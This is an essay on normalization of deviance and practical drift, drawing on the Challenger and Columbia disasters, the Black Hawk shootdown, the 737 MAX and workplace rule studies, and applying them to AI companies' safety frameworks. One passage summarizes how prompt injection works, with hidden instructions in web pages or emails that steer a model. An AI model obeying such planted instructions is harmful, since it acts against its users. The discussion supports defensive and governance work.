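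Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, disliked her explanation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had a point, since seven of the 15 working engineers on the conference call opposed the launch, and a culture that all 15 shared can't easily explain why only some of them did. The forecast was about −1°C, and the engineers had too few test results below 12°C to know whether the rings would seal. NASA's managers took this as a lack of proof that the launch was dangerous, although nobody had shown that it was safe either.

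### Columbia and the foam

Vaughan warned at the end of her 1996 book that NASA was again cutting costs and that most of its new leaders had not lived through the Challenger disaster. She predicted another accident. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the wing.

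NASA had seen foam come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, as Sedlar and colleagues recount from the official investigation. Staff first recorded it as an in-flight anomaly, then downgraded it to an "action item" only months before the accident. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam loss, but NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance matter, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online teaching text about risk.

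The Columbia accident is probably the best evidence for Vaughan's theory, because she predicted another accident before it happened. But she didn't say when it would happen or which part would fail, and the shuttle was dangerous enough that another accident was likely eventually, even under good management. NASA flew 87 missions safely between the two disasters. The similarity between the two histories is more persuasive than the prediction. Before both accidents, staff repeatedly saw the shuttle survive a known fault and gave the fault a less alarming label.

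In 2013, Robin Dillon and colleagues counted the anomalies that NASA staff reported on each shuttle mission and found that the number fell in the years before both the Challenger and Columbia disasters. They thought staff had stopped reporting familiar problems rather than fixed them, which would make a falling count a possible warning sign. But the count would also fall if the shuttle were becoming more reliable, so someone monitoring it in 2002 would have had to inspect the hardware to know which was happening.

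### Practical drift in the Black Hawk shootdown

In Vaughan's account, engineers followed their procedures while their idea of acceptable damage changed. But Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, described a case in which people moved away from the procedures. He called this practical drift, which his publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

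His case was an accident on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. All 26 people on the helicopters died. The weather was clear, and an AWACS radar aircraft was supposed to be controlling both flights.

Snook explained the accident in four stages, which Bisbey (2014) describes individually in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*. The stages depend on how much different groups need each other at a given moment and on whether people are following written rules or responding to the task in front of them. The facts in Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* fit the stages fairly well.

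The process starts with design, when planners write rules for the worst case and make many groups rely on each other. In Iraq, fighters had to search the zone for hostile aircraft before any other allied aircraft entered. Everyone in the zone was supposed to use the same radio frequency and identification code. The rules of engagement were written to slow pilots down before they fired.

Next, people try to follow all the rules on ordinary days. The helicopters often flew to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, and the original rule would have made them wait for the fighters every time. Snook considered this stage unstable because the rules require more than the work seems to need.

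Each group then settles into practices that suit its own work. The helicopters got an official exception that let them enter before the fighters, but nobody told the fighter pilots. The helicopter crews also stayed on the radio frequency they used on the way to the zone and kept the identification code for flights in Turkey. Air Force briefings came to use a simplified version of the rules of engagement. This stage can last a long time because everything works. Six months before the accident, helicopter pilots complained that fighters kept locking their radar on to them, but nothing changed.

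Failure comes when an unusual event makes the groups depend on each other again, and each assumes that the others are still following the original rules. The F-15 pilots detected two slow aircraft that were not sending the right code. The AWACS controllers first said they had no radar contacts there, then said they did, but never suggested that the aircraft might be friendly. The lead pilot flew past, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman said "tally two", meaning only that he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as agreement, and both pilots fired.

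Practical drift explains only part of this accident. The exception for the helicopters was official, and staff had presented the separate radio frequency to the commander as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' new anti-jamming radios. Leveson and colleagues therefore explain the accident as a failure of control, in which commanders changed the rules for one group without adjusting the procedures of another group that relied on those rules. An AI company might make the same mistake if it exempted a research team from an access rule and forgot to tell the people who monitor its models.

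The two explanations suggest different remedies. Leveson and colleagues' account implies that whoever grants an exception must tell everyone whose safety depends on the old rule. Bisbey warns that organisations usually respond to a failure by adding more procedures, which widens the gap between the rules and ordinary work and starts the cycle again. Both could be good advice, but official investigators identified more than 130 mistakes in the shootdown, enough to support almost any theory of it.

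### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019 after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down because of faulty sensor data. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) retells the history from a congressional investigation and other published accounts. To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing modified an old design instead of starting again. This was quicker and cheaper, and spared airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators.

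MCAS was originally a minor system for rare situations in which the nose pointed steeply upward. During development, Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees acting as representatives of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did much of the safety analysis. Some FAA engineers raised concerns about the certification, but their managers overruled them.

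The small steps and the regulator's trust in a company with a good record resemble what happened at NASA. But the case fits Vaughan's concept less well than Columbia does. NASA's engineers were reassured because they had seen the same damage many times. Boeing made the crucial changes to MCAS before the aircraft carried passengers, so there was no series of uneventful flights to reassure anyone. Barkett and colleagues also write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and that the company's culture overrode their concerns, which is closer to the explanation Vaughan rejected for Challenger. Commercial pressure and weak oversight can cause a disaster even if nobody has started treating a warning sign as normal.

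### Thirty-three papers from other industries

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed research on the concept outside the space programme. In February 2021 they searched four databases for papers on the normalization of deviance or of risk, found 147, and kept the 33 that dealt with safety in high-risk industries. Fourteen were about healthcare, four about oil and gas, three about rail, two about aviation and one about nuclear power. Most of the others covered chemical and other process plants, firefighting or food production, and three did not focus on a single industry.

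The first author sorted relevant passages from the papers into themes, and the team combined these into a model. In the model, pressure to produce, poor leadership, workplace culture and badly designed procedures encourage people to deviate. If nothing bad happens, they come to think the risk is smaller, and the deviation becomes the starting point for the next one. The cycle continues until there is an accident or someone responds properly to an early warning.

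Many examples are ordinary. Clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the anaesthetic has fully worn off, to free the operating theatre. Others skip scanning a medicine's barcode because the scanner is faulty and the dose is due. On some routes, train drivers see caution signals for the whole journey, so the signals lose much of their meaning.

New protections can also make people feel safe enough to bypass the old ones. This could easily happen at an AI company, where a team that has just installed better user monitoring may feel less need to finish a long series of tests before release.

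Most of these examples are departures from procedure, so they are closer to Snook's drift than to what Vaughan saw at NASA. Sedlar and colleagues say normalization arises when people repeatedly deviate from standard operating procedures. The term has broadened since 1996, and evidence of normalization in the broad sense doesn't necessarily support claims about the narrow one.

Coverage also differed by industry. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but only three discussed how staff lose their sense of risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries. One reason may be that clinicians sometimes deviate because they think it is better for the patient. Sedlar and colleagues also suggest that medicine's habit of blaming individuals makes careless attitudes harder to discuss. The difference could equally reflect what researchers in each field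 chose to write about.

The evidence in these papers is weak. Twenty-one of the 33 relied on secondary data, and another seven were case studies. Because so many were conceptual, Sedlar and colleagues did not grade their quality. They also searched for the term itself, so they found mostly authors who already thought the concept applied. A researcher who spent a year at a refinery and saw no normalization of deviance would have had little reason to use the phrase. The review is a useful guide to how people explain normalization, but we can't use it to estimate how common normalization is or how often it leads to accidents.

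### Telling drift from sensible adaptation

Nearly all work departs somewhat from written procedure. In 1997 the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why such departures might tend towards danger. He pictured an organisation moving around in a space with three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, unmanageable workloads and accidents. Managers push away from bankruptcy and workers push away from overload, and both tend to move the organisation towards the accident boundary. People notice debts and tiredness every week, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they cross it. That boundary can also move when the technology changes.

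Critics reply that most adaptation is harmless or helpful. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argued that there may be as many deviations before a safe outcome as before an accident. Another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, wrote that variation in how people work is normally "a drift to success", because it is how they learn to handle uncertainty.

Vaughan's later research supports them. For *Dead Reckoning* (2021), she observed and interviewed air traffic controllers at four facilities, none of them chosen because of a disaster. She found that the controllers' improvisation helped keep the system safe. An inspector who saw only a list of their departures from standard practice might have found it as worrying as a list from the Black Hawk units.

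Hindsight makes the problem worse. Vaughan criticised the presidential commission for taking testimony from the seven engineers who had opposed the launch but from none of those who had supported it. The commission was also shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" on NASA's charts for the boosters, but it hadn't looked at the charts for other parts, where the same words appeared. More than 700 parts had the same failure rating as the boosters.

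This last fact also complicates Vaughan's theory. She reconstructed in detail how NASA came to accept the risk from one part that failed. Without similar histories of the parts that never failed, it is hard to know whether the same sequence of warning, analysis and acceptance usually ends without a failure.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 factories tolerate a recurring warning sign and another 1,000 fix it. Over ten years, ten of the tolerant factories and two of the others have a serious accident. Investigators would find tolerance behind ten of the 12 accidents, and they would be right to think it dangerous, since it made an accident five times as likely. But anyone who predicted an accident at a particular tolerant factory would be wrong 99% of the time. Neither figure can be calculated from studies of accidents, because they cover only the 12 factories that had one.

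Defenders of the concept have some good replies. One is that Vaughan did not have to judge NASA in hindsight, because the engineers' own records, written years before the accident, described the damage as a sign of danger. *Rasmussen and practical drift* also replies to Dekker that broken procedures are only one part of drift. People's sense of risk, their priorities and their dealings with other organisations change too, and a list of violations does not capture those changes.

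Defenders can also point out that a good record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each shuttle launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38% chance of completing 24 launches safely. A run of safe outcomes therefore doesn't show that a particular deviation is harmless, even if most deviations are.

Before an accident, someone could check whether people have any evidence for a new practice besides the fact that nothing has gone wrong. They could also check whether everyone who relied on the old rule knows that it has changed (the F-15 pilots did not). NASA would partly have passed the first check, because its engineers had done a lot of careful analysis, but they didn't have enough data for a launch as cold as Challenger's.

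Vaughan has also broadened the concept considerably. In 2004 she wrote that the gradual acceptance of anomalies is "part of all change", and found similar patterns in failing relationships and in attitudes to sex in the media. If she is right, evidence that a company is normalizing deviance isn't enough to tell whether it is in serious danger or simply changing.

### Applying the concept to AI companies

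The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI products in a 2025 essay, which Willison quotes. He objects that companies let unreliable output from language models trigger important actions. The danger is greatest with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies relax and may stop having a person check what the model does. Past success is especially weak evidence in security, because it may mean only that no capable attacker has tried yet. Rehberger was writing about insecure products, so his argument applies to frontier safety frameworks only by extension.

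In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that an AI company could complete every step of its safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift takes place in how people carry out the steps. They took four mechanisms from earlier research on organisational failures and illustrated them with Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two of the mechanisms, production pressure and structural secrecy, are close to Vaughan's causes. The other two give more weight to past success and weak regulators than her three causes did.

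| Mechanism | Earlier case | Proposed counterpart at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had to prove that it was unsafe | Competition between companies and between countries puts the burden of proof on people who want to slow down |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles kept returning safely with damaged O-rings | When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, people trust both the model and the tests more |
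| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally, so the people who could have acted never heard of them | Safety teams, product teams and leaders have different information, and warnings may not affect a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

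The claim about oversight has the best support, since anyone can read the frameworks and see how much the companies decide for themselves. But "erosion" may be the wrong word. The FAA had regulated Boeing for decades before it came to depend on the company's employees. AI companies never had such a regulator, and the laws in California and the European Union have recently added some outside obligations.

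There is less evidence that the burden of proof has shifted. Three of the four works that Barkett and colleagues cite for this shift date from 2014 to 2018, before any frontier safety framework existed, so they can't describe how companies apply one. OpenAI says it has sometimes done the reverse when its tests were inconclusive. To judge whether the burden has shifted, we would need to know how often companies do this and whether they still do it when a launch is close.

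As evidence of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their company put products first. This looks more like open disagreement than secrecy, because people who resign in protest have noticed the danger and leaders who overrule a warning have usually heard it. Under structural secrecy as Vaughan describes it, both sides would sincerely believe that the risk was small. Barkett and colleagues reply that several former employees describe standards slipping over a series of releases in which nothing visibly went wrong, which would be closer to what happened at NASA.

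They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of normalization inside an AI company, and say that the full record of such a process exists only after the disaster it leads to. Resignations and rewritten policies could also occur at companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they suggest checking whether policy changes follow new safety information or rivals' moves.

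Barkett and colleagues also admit that AI failures are harder to interpret than O-ring damage, which they think makes the danger greater. Engineers could measure how much of an O-ring had burned away, but AI developers often can't tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign. This uncertainty also makes the concept of normalization of deviance harder to apply, because a group can't drift from a standard it never had. Where a company has set a numerical pass mark for a test, researchers could at least look for a gradual change in how staff treat results close to it.

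People who work on AI safety also know far more about these risks than NASA's staff did before Challenger. Many have read the accident literature, and the companies employ large safety teams. Barkett and colleagues answer that awareness won't prevent normalization if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify. The Columbia accident gives their answer some support, since NASA had received two official reports on Challenger and still came to accept the loss of foam.

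Their recommendations therefore focus on organizational structure. They want safety staff to report to people outside the chain of command that is under pressure to launch, each stage of a release to require positive evidence of safety, and companies to record safety objections and answer them in writing. Those records could be useful well before any accident. Vaughan could trace how NASA's judgement changed only because a presidential commission forced the agency to hand over its files. No outside researcher has published a comparable history of an AI company's launch decisions.

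## Fieldwork on how workers follow, bend and repair safety rules

Researchers who study a workplace where nothing has gone wrong may judge rule-breakers more kindly than accident investigators do, because investigators usually know which broken rule to look for and the researchers do not. Mascini studied why the staff of a coke factory broke safety rules, and their reasons made him doubt the usual assumption that the rules are good and the people who break them are wrong. He thought a disaster inquiry would probably not have led him to this conclusion, because it is hard to assign blame fairly when you know what happened next.

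Since the 1940s, researchers have studied how people handle rules in factories and laboratories, on motorways and at blasting sites. They found plenty of corner-cutting, but also workers and inspectors who turned vague or unworkable rules into ones people could follow. Similarly, the air traffic controllers Vaughan studied kept their system safe by improvising.

### Who wants the rule

In the late 1940s, a team led by the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner studied a gypsum mine and the attached wallboard factory. Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy* summarises his 1954 book about the study. The plant's old manager, whom Gouldner called Old Doug, had given workers a lot of freedom and forgiven rule-breaking. Senior managers replaced him with a stricter man, Vincent Peele, and told Peele to raise production. Peele was insecure and under pressure, and the easy-going atmosphere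 soon disappeared.

Gouldner sorted the plant's rules by who supported them. In what he called mock bureaucracy, neither workers nor managers took a rule seriously, usually because someone outside the plant had imposed it. His best-known example was the smoking ban, which the insurance company wanted and people ignored unless an inspector was coming. In punishment-centred bureaucracy, one side forced a rule on the other, as when managers penalised workers for absence. In representative bureaucracy, both sides thought a rule made sense and expected each other to follow it. His main example was the plant's safety programme.

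A safety rule can fail to win support even though nobody wants to get hurt. The smoking ban failed because the people at the plant had no part in making it and saw little point in it. A clause that an AI company adds to its framework to satisfy a regulator could fail the same way, even if it is sensible.

In 1963, Joseph Bensman and Israel Gerver described a rule that doesn't fit neatly into any of these patterns. One of them had worked in an American aircraft factory, where assemblers sometimes found that a bolt would not go into its nut because the parts were slightly out of line. It was faster to cut a new thread with a hard steel tool called a tap than to take the section apart and start again. But the new thread gripped less well and hid the misalignment, so the factory banned taps, and a worker could lose his job just for owning one.

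Many workers owned a tap despite the ban. Experienced assemblers showed newcomers how to use it, and foremen with production targets to meet tolerated this as long as the work was neat and the inspectors didn't see. If an inspector caught someone, the foreman gave him a stern lecture and usually did nothing more, so anyone who counted the lectures would have wrongly concluded that the factory enforced the rule strictly. The ban still had some effect, since workers saved the tap for awkward bolts and used it with care.

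### Road crews and the risks they cannot see

In *Catching them at it*, Iszatt-White (2007) studied the road construction and maintenance division of a large British company. She interviewed managers and supervisors, took the safety training, attended safety meetings, rode with the crews that patch potholes and talked to workers over lunch. On motorways and major construction sites, a safety officer or supervisor had to accompany her, which kept those visits short. The workers apologised when they swore in front of her, so they may also have been more careful than usual about safety while she was there.

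She distinguished two kinds of risk. The first is "invisible" because the harm comes years later. Long use of drills and saws can cause vibration white finger, a painful and disabling condition of the hands. Most workers knew someone who had it, but when she asked about the danger, they tended to say they had done the job for 20 years without trouble. She saw men using pneumatic drills without the anti-vibration gloves the company supplied, and continuing past the legal daily limit.

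The second kind is "uncontrollable". One crew had closed a motorway lane exactly as the regulations required when a passing driver had a heart attack, went through the cones and killed two people.

These risks call for different behaviour. A worker has to trust the rule over his own experience to avoid white finger, but he has to keep watching the traffic to avoid a stray car, and being preoccupied with rules may make him worse at that. Sometimes he faces both kinds of risk at once, as when ear defenders protect his hearing but stop him from noticing a lorry behind him. Two workers solved this by having one cut the road surface in ear defenders while the other watched the traffic and pulled him aside by the arm. Iszatt-White doubts there is a general way for a worker to know when to comply and when to use his judgement.

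She saw some workers fake compliance. Drivers leaving a depot pretended to fasten their seat belts as they passed a sign about them. Workers had to record how long they used vibrating tools, but they estimated the time at the end of the day, which let them finish jobs they would otherwise have had to leave. The completed timesheets would have satisfied an auditor who never visited a site. Managers ignored the practice because enforcing the limit on tool use would have meant rescheduling work or reorganising the crews.

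One foreman developed white finger while bringing a late tree-clearing contract back on schedule. Nobody told him to exceed the limit, but his superiors congratulated him on catching up, although they knew the site had only one chainsaw operator and, as he put it, "the numbers just didn't add up". He didn't resent the company, and afterwards he pressed it to train more operators. At an AI company, praising a team for finishing its safety tests in half the usual time could similarly encourage people to skip required steps without being told to.

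Other violations arose from flaws in the rule itself. The company required everyone to wear hard hats, even workers who ran across three lanes of motorway carrying signs, with the hats bouncing on their heads. It eventually allowed local exceptions, but workers were still complaining about the old rule when Iszatt-White spoke to them. A site manager thought fear of discipline had made crews worry about keeping their signs clean and upright when they should have been watching the traffic.

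Crews also repaired rules. On the contracts with the lowest accident rates, workers brought problems to regular meetings called Safety Action Groups. At one, a worker said that anti-vibration gloves got stuck in the grip of a tool, so he couldn't easily pull his hand out. The contract manager agreed to try different combinations of gloves and tools, and insisted on starting before the next meeting. Some of the men who left their gloves off may have had a reason that no safety manager had asked about. However, Iszatt-White gives no accident figures, and the safer contracts may have had easier work or better managers.

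### What firefighters do with a list of orders

American wildland firefighters work under 10 Standard Firefighting Orders and 18 "Watchout Situations". Officials compiled the orders in 1957 based on what earlier fatal fires had in common. The orders are broad instructions, such as to base all action on current and expected weather, and it isn't always obvious whether someone has obeyed them.

Investigators have treated firefighting safety rules as exact. After a fire killed 14 firefighters in 1994, the federal report blamed the dead for breaking the rules, and one firefighter faced criminal charges after another fatal fire in 2001. But the report on a 2013 fire that killed 19 recommended treating the rules as principles that people have to interpret. Jahn (2016) recounts this history in *Adapting Safety Rules in a High Reliability Context*, a study of how two helicopter crews used the rules.

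Jahn had been a wildland firefighter for eight years, and spent two weeks at each crew's base, interviewing 27 members in total. Fires are too dangerous and unpredictable for a researcher to observe these conversations as they happen, so the study relies on what crew members remembered.

At the crew Jahn called Manzanita, nearly half the members were in their first year there, and the veterans used the rules to teach them. One rule requires a safety zone, ideally a large area that has already burned and can't burn again. A veteran described looking out of the helicopter with the newcomers, pointing out which way the wind was pushing the fire, and asking them where the best burned ground was. This taught the newcomers what "safety zone" meant on that hillside. At the end of the day, the crew compared what they had done with the rules. Their supervisor admitted that it was sometimes hard to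 follow all ten orders, and thought the important thing was to notice when this happened and discuss it.

Members of the other crew, West Fork, averaged 11 seasons' experience and expected each other to act independently. They were more likely to use the rules to win arguments. One member, Robin, recalled a firefighter from a mixed group who was impatient to start. The others went through a risk checklist, answered "no" to one item after another, and showed him the result. Robin concluded that "when things are moving too fast, just take out your rules". This supports Hauptmann's point that written rules are also a resource for the people who have to follow them.

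Rules were less help to crews in dealing with senior people. In debriefings after a day on a large fire, crews who had received unsafe orders often said nothing, because the person in charge could punish them. West Fork's members, though, told Jahn that they made a point of speaking up.

The two crews did the same job under the same rules, so the written rules can't explain the difference between them. Jahn attributes it to each crew's experience and to how members expected to treat each other. But Jahn had worked at West Fork for three years, and people tend to remember their own arguments favourably. The interviews also don't show which crew was safer.

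### How university staff made vague rules workable

*Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) provides the best evidence that ordinary staff can strengthen safety rules. It describes an American research university with more than 500 laboratories, given the pseudonym Eastern. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected Eastern for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations, although the university had no history of spills or leaks. The EPA and the university considered all but one of the violations minor. The serious one was that every laboratory did things its own way and nobody could tell who was responsible for what. To settle the matter, Eastern promised to build a management system for safety and the environment. A team of ethnographers followed the work from 2001 to 2007 in committee meetings, offices and laboratories.

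The system made scientists responsible for safety in their own laboratories and gave each department a coordinator to help them, though some small departments shared one. The coordinators had worked in laboratories but weren't experts in radiation, chemicals or biological hazards. Their documents included a question about whether researchers stored chemicals "appropriately when not in use", without defining "appropriately" or specifying whether five minutes counted as "not in use". Eastern's specialists knew much more, but mostly ignored the coordinators and expected the scheme to go away.

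One early problem was the city's rule that corridors must be free of obstruction. Eastern's corridors contained freezers, bicycles and shelves of experiments. Scientists kept asking a coordinator how much space had to be clear, so he asked a safety specialist for a number. The specialist had none, because he judged each corridor from experience. A city inspector had recently emptied a building until he thought its corridors were clear enough, which can ruin running experiments. Evaluators at an AI company would be in a similar position if a product team asked them how large a change to a model must be to count as significant.

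The coordinators began to meet every week. A senior administrator had suggested the meetings as a place to complain about difficult scientists, but within half an hour the coordinators were comparing what they knew. They spent a long time trying to work out what people could pour down a laboratory sink. The specialists gave contradictory advice, so the coordinators also asked scientists, colleagues at other universities, building staff and one coordinator's spouse, who knew how much bleach it takes to disinfect blood.

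Many scientists believed that equipment in the basement purified whatever they poured down the drain. The coordinators found that this had once been true in one old building. Some buildings from the 1960s also had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid, but later renovations had removed or disconnected many of them. For years the specialists had given laboratories different advice depending on their plumbing, without explaining why. When scientists moved to another building, they kept their old habits and taught them to younger colleagues.

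The scientists were following advice that had been correct in another building, and they had never known the reason for it. Nobody was in a hurry or ignoring a warning, which makes this a different kind of decay from the one in the vibration records.

The coordinators settled on a sticker above the sinks that listed 11 categories of substances people could pour away. Everything else had to go into bottles for a waste contractor. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory, and that this one would create unnecessary waste where a sink had working treatment. The coordinators accepted the extra waste to get a rule people could follow in any building, and planned to agree local variations where they made sense.

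In the seventh year the EPA returned and declared Eastern compliant. It knew that people still broke some rules, but was satisfied that the university could now find out and respond. Huising and Silbey argued that this was possible because inspectors were going to come back, the coordinators had plenty of unscheduled time, and their managers left them alone.

Eastern was a favourable case because its leaders were committed to the project and spent a lot of money on it. Even there, some coordinators never joined the group, and senior administrators credited its results to talented individuals. Those administrators could easily have filled the coordinators' spare time with other duties without realising what they were giving up.

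Some organisations make this kind of repair an official part of the work. In the 1990s, the French sociologist Mathilde Bourrier compared how nuclear plants, including two in the United States, organised maintenance. She found that crews could follow written procedures closely if someone with the authority to correct faulty ones was nearby. Where official changes were slow, crews tended to adapt procedures informally, which left the faulty text in place for the next crew.

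### Police at the blasting site

*How institutions enhance mindfulness* (Kudesia, Lang and Reb, 2020) studies a Chinese company that carries out explosive blasting for mines, quarries, roads and dams. The police regulate this industry. They license the firms and workers and visit the sites, in some cases every day. The study draws mainly on 15 interviews with managers, workers and on-site regulators, some of them former blasters. One researcher also visited blasting sites, attended meetings and followed a worker through his daily work.

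Kudesia and colleagues distinguish a rule's content from its salience, which is how much people have it in mind while they work. Training and exams teach the content. The police in this city ran 72 hours of compulsory training, followed by a computer test with different questions on each screen to prevent cheating. Licensed workers still broke rules they knew well. One rule required everyone to withdraw 200 metres before a blast. A former blaster who had become a regulator said this was impossible in a tunnel, and that the teams working behind the blasters went back only about 50 metres because going the full distance would have delayed them.

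The police visits were useful mainly because they drew attention to safety. The police counted the explosives and checked whether anyone had brought a phone or a lighter. They could make every team leave the danger area, including teams from other companies, over whom the blasters had no authority. Managers and workers said they were also more careful simply because the police were there.

When the regulators found a mistake, they usually began by correcting it on the spot. One noticed that most of a team were attaching detonators in the wrong direction. The blasters told him it didn't matter as long as the charge exploded, and he pointed out that two of their charges had failed to explode. For repeated problems, the police could stop the whole project until the team corrected them. They might also make the company hold a meeting for everyone because one worker had carried cigarettes on to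 the site. If a team forgot to upload its explosives records, the police locked the record system for the entire company, which halted all its projects. One regulator said that the team he supervised now "doesn't dare forget" to upload them.

Influence also ran the other way. Police officers read technical books and questioned the workers about them, and regulators made the rules more detailed as they learned from accidents.

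These accounts may be too favourable. The police could end an interviewee's career, and some interviewees were regulators assessing their own work. Interviewees compared their sites with places where supervision was looser, but Kudesia and colleagues report no accident rates for either. The company also had an excellent record, so the study can't show what frequent visits would achieve at a careless company.

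Strict enforcement seems to have worked better among the blasters than among the British road crews, whom it distracted from the traffic. This may be because at least some of the regulators had done the job themselves and inspected its dangerous parts, or because the blasters agreed with the regulators. One project director wanted the police to be strict because it was "beneficial for our own safety". This agreement resembles Gouldner's representative bureaucracy, even though the penalties were severe.

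### Hale and Borys's two models

Safety researchers disagree about what rules are for. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule or working safely?*, reviewed the literature since 1986 and found two models. In the first, rules are fixed limits that experts work out in advance and managers impose, and a violation is bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, rules are adaptable know-how, and workers are the experts, with much of their skill lying in fitting a rule to the situation.

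Hartley, Dainty and colleagues summarise the drawbacks of each model in *The fog of work*. Fixed rules help novices and suit the few actions that are always forbidden, but they work badly in unexpected situations and encourage blame. They can also put workers in a double bind, where either following the procedure or departing from it may cause an accident. Adaptable rules work better in messy situations, but are hard for novices to learn and for outsiders to audit.

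Hartley and colleagues then studied healthcare, construction and logistics, with an ethnographer spending 25 days in each organisation. Workers in all three industries mixed the two models. Delivery drivers, for example, combined their formal training in lifting with tricks they had picked up from colleagues. Whether workers asked for help with a heavy object depended on how near and how busy their colleagues were. Fixed rules were more common in controlled settings, while experts in changeable settings had more freedom.

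The wording of a rule also affects how much freedom it leaves workers. *Mind the gap* (Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes, 2017) uses a common division of rules into three types. Performance goals specify only what people must achieve, process rules specify how they must reach a decision, and action rules specify exactly what to do. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is a performance goal. Its requirement that the Safety Advisory Group review the test results before a launch is a process rule. A line of code that blocks any release lacking a completed test record is an action rule. Problems arise when people mistake one type for another, as investigators did when they treated the firefighters' orders as exact instructions.

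Hale and Borys proposed a cycle for managing rules that would combine the strengths of both models. It centres on monitoring and adapting rules, whereas most organisations put their effort into writing and enforcing them. Hale and Borys argue that the people who follow a rule should help to write it and, more importantly, help to keep it up to date. They do this by talking regularly with their immediate supervisors, who in turn consult technical, safety and legal experts. HSM Search's *New guidance to help bosses better protect their workforces* reports that practical guidance based on their work has nine steps. Hale and Borys offered the cycle as a benchmark for others to test in the field, so its success is not yet established.

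Exceptions show how such a cycle could work. Suppose a road worker can't safely carry a sign across a motorway while wearing a hard hat. He tells his supervisor, who either stops the job or allows the exception and writes down what happened and why. Safety experts later read the records from many crews. If the same exception keeps coming up, they change the rule. If it has come up only once, they may leave the rule alone. If it was dangerous, they explain why and enforce the rule. They then tell the crews what they decided, because workers who hear nothing back will probably stop reporting.

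The record of an exception has to include its reason and limits. Eastern's specialists had granted sensible exceptions for sinks with treatment tanks, but the scientists remembered only that they could pour acid away. Other groups may also need to know about it, as the helicopter crews' exception over Iraq showed. It helps to ask what the original rule was for. Weichbrodt (2015) lists three functions in the title of *Safety rules as instruments for organizational control, coordination and knowledge*. A manager who thinks of a rule only as a means of control may approve an exception without noticing that another team relies on the rule to predict what people will do.

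Participation in writing rules is harder to arrange when the workforce keeps changing. Lofquist and colleagues studied a Norwegian company that builds concrete structures for the oil industry. They found that staff who had helped create rules felt more ownership of them, which affected how they carried them out. But the company hired thousands of workers through subcontractors and handed them the rules at the gate. One executive said the company couldn't "go out in the street and ask them what they think". An AI company that hires outside contractors to test its models could have the same difficulty.

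### When rules hold, and what carries over to AI

Together these studies suggest seven conditions that affect whether workers keep to a rule. The evidence for each condition comes from only a few workplaces, and several of the researchers chose organisations with unusually good records or committed leaders.

| Condition | Where rules held or improved | Where rules decayed |
|---|---|---|
| The people who follow the rule see its point | The gypsum plant's safety programme | The same plant's smoking ban |
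| Staff have enough time and people to comply | Eastern's coordinators, with their unscheduled hours | Limits on vibrating tools when a contract was late |
| Someone can quickly correct a faulty rule | Nuclear plants with procedure experts close at hand | Hard hats on the motorway |
| Reasons and limits stay attached to exceptions | Eastern's agreed list for all sinks | The specialists' unexplained advice about drains |
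| Knowledgeable outsiders return and can impose costs | Police at the blasting sites | The aircraft factory, where foremen shielded tap users from inspectors |
| Junior people can object safely | Robin's use of the risk checklist | Silent debriefings after large fires |
| Harm follows soon after the violation | Workers who put on goggles after an eye injury | Hearing loss and white finger |

**Time and staff.** This condition probably applies to AI companies with little change. A launch date creates the same kind of pressure as a tree-clearing contract that is running late, and managers can reward people for meeting the date without telling them to skip a test. An outsider could check whether staff had enough time by comparing the hours a set of tests requires with the hours the staff had.

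**Exceptions and their reasons.** Software makes it easier to lose the reason for an exception, because an engineer can copy a setting from one project to another in seconds. But the problem is also easier to prevent in software. Eastern's coordinators had to reconstruct 40 years of plumbing from old blueprints and conversations, while most software teams already use tools that record who changed a line of code and when. These teams could also require a reason and an expiry date for every exception to a safety check.

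**Quick corrections.** AI companies can change internal procedures much faster than nuclear plants. This would help them fix bad rules, but a team under pressure could also use that speed to weaken rules that work. The plants Bourrier studied had the advantage that experts with the authority to change procedures made the corrections. An AI company would need a similar separation between the team that wants an exception and the person who approves it.

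Outside inspection currently carries over less well to AI labs. The Chinese police could stop work that day, and the EPA had a legal agreement to enforce. In California, the Attorney General can seek penalties from an AI company that breaks its own framework, but that falls well short of having an inspector on site who understands the work.

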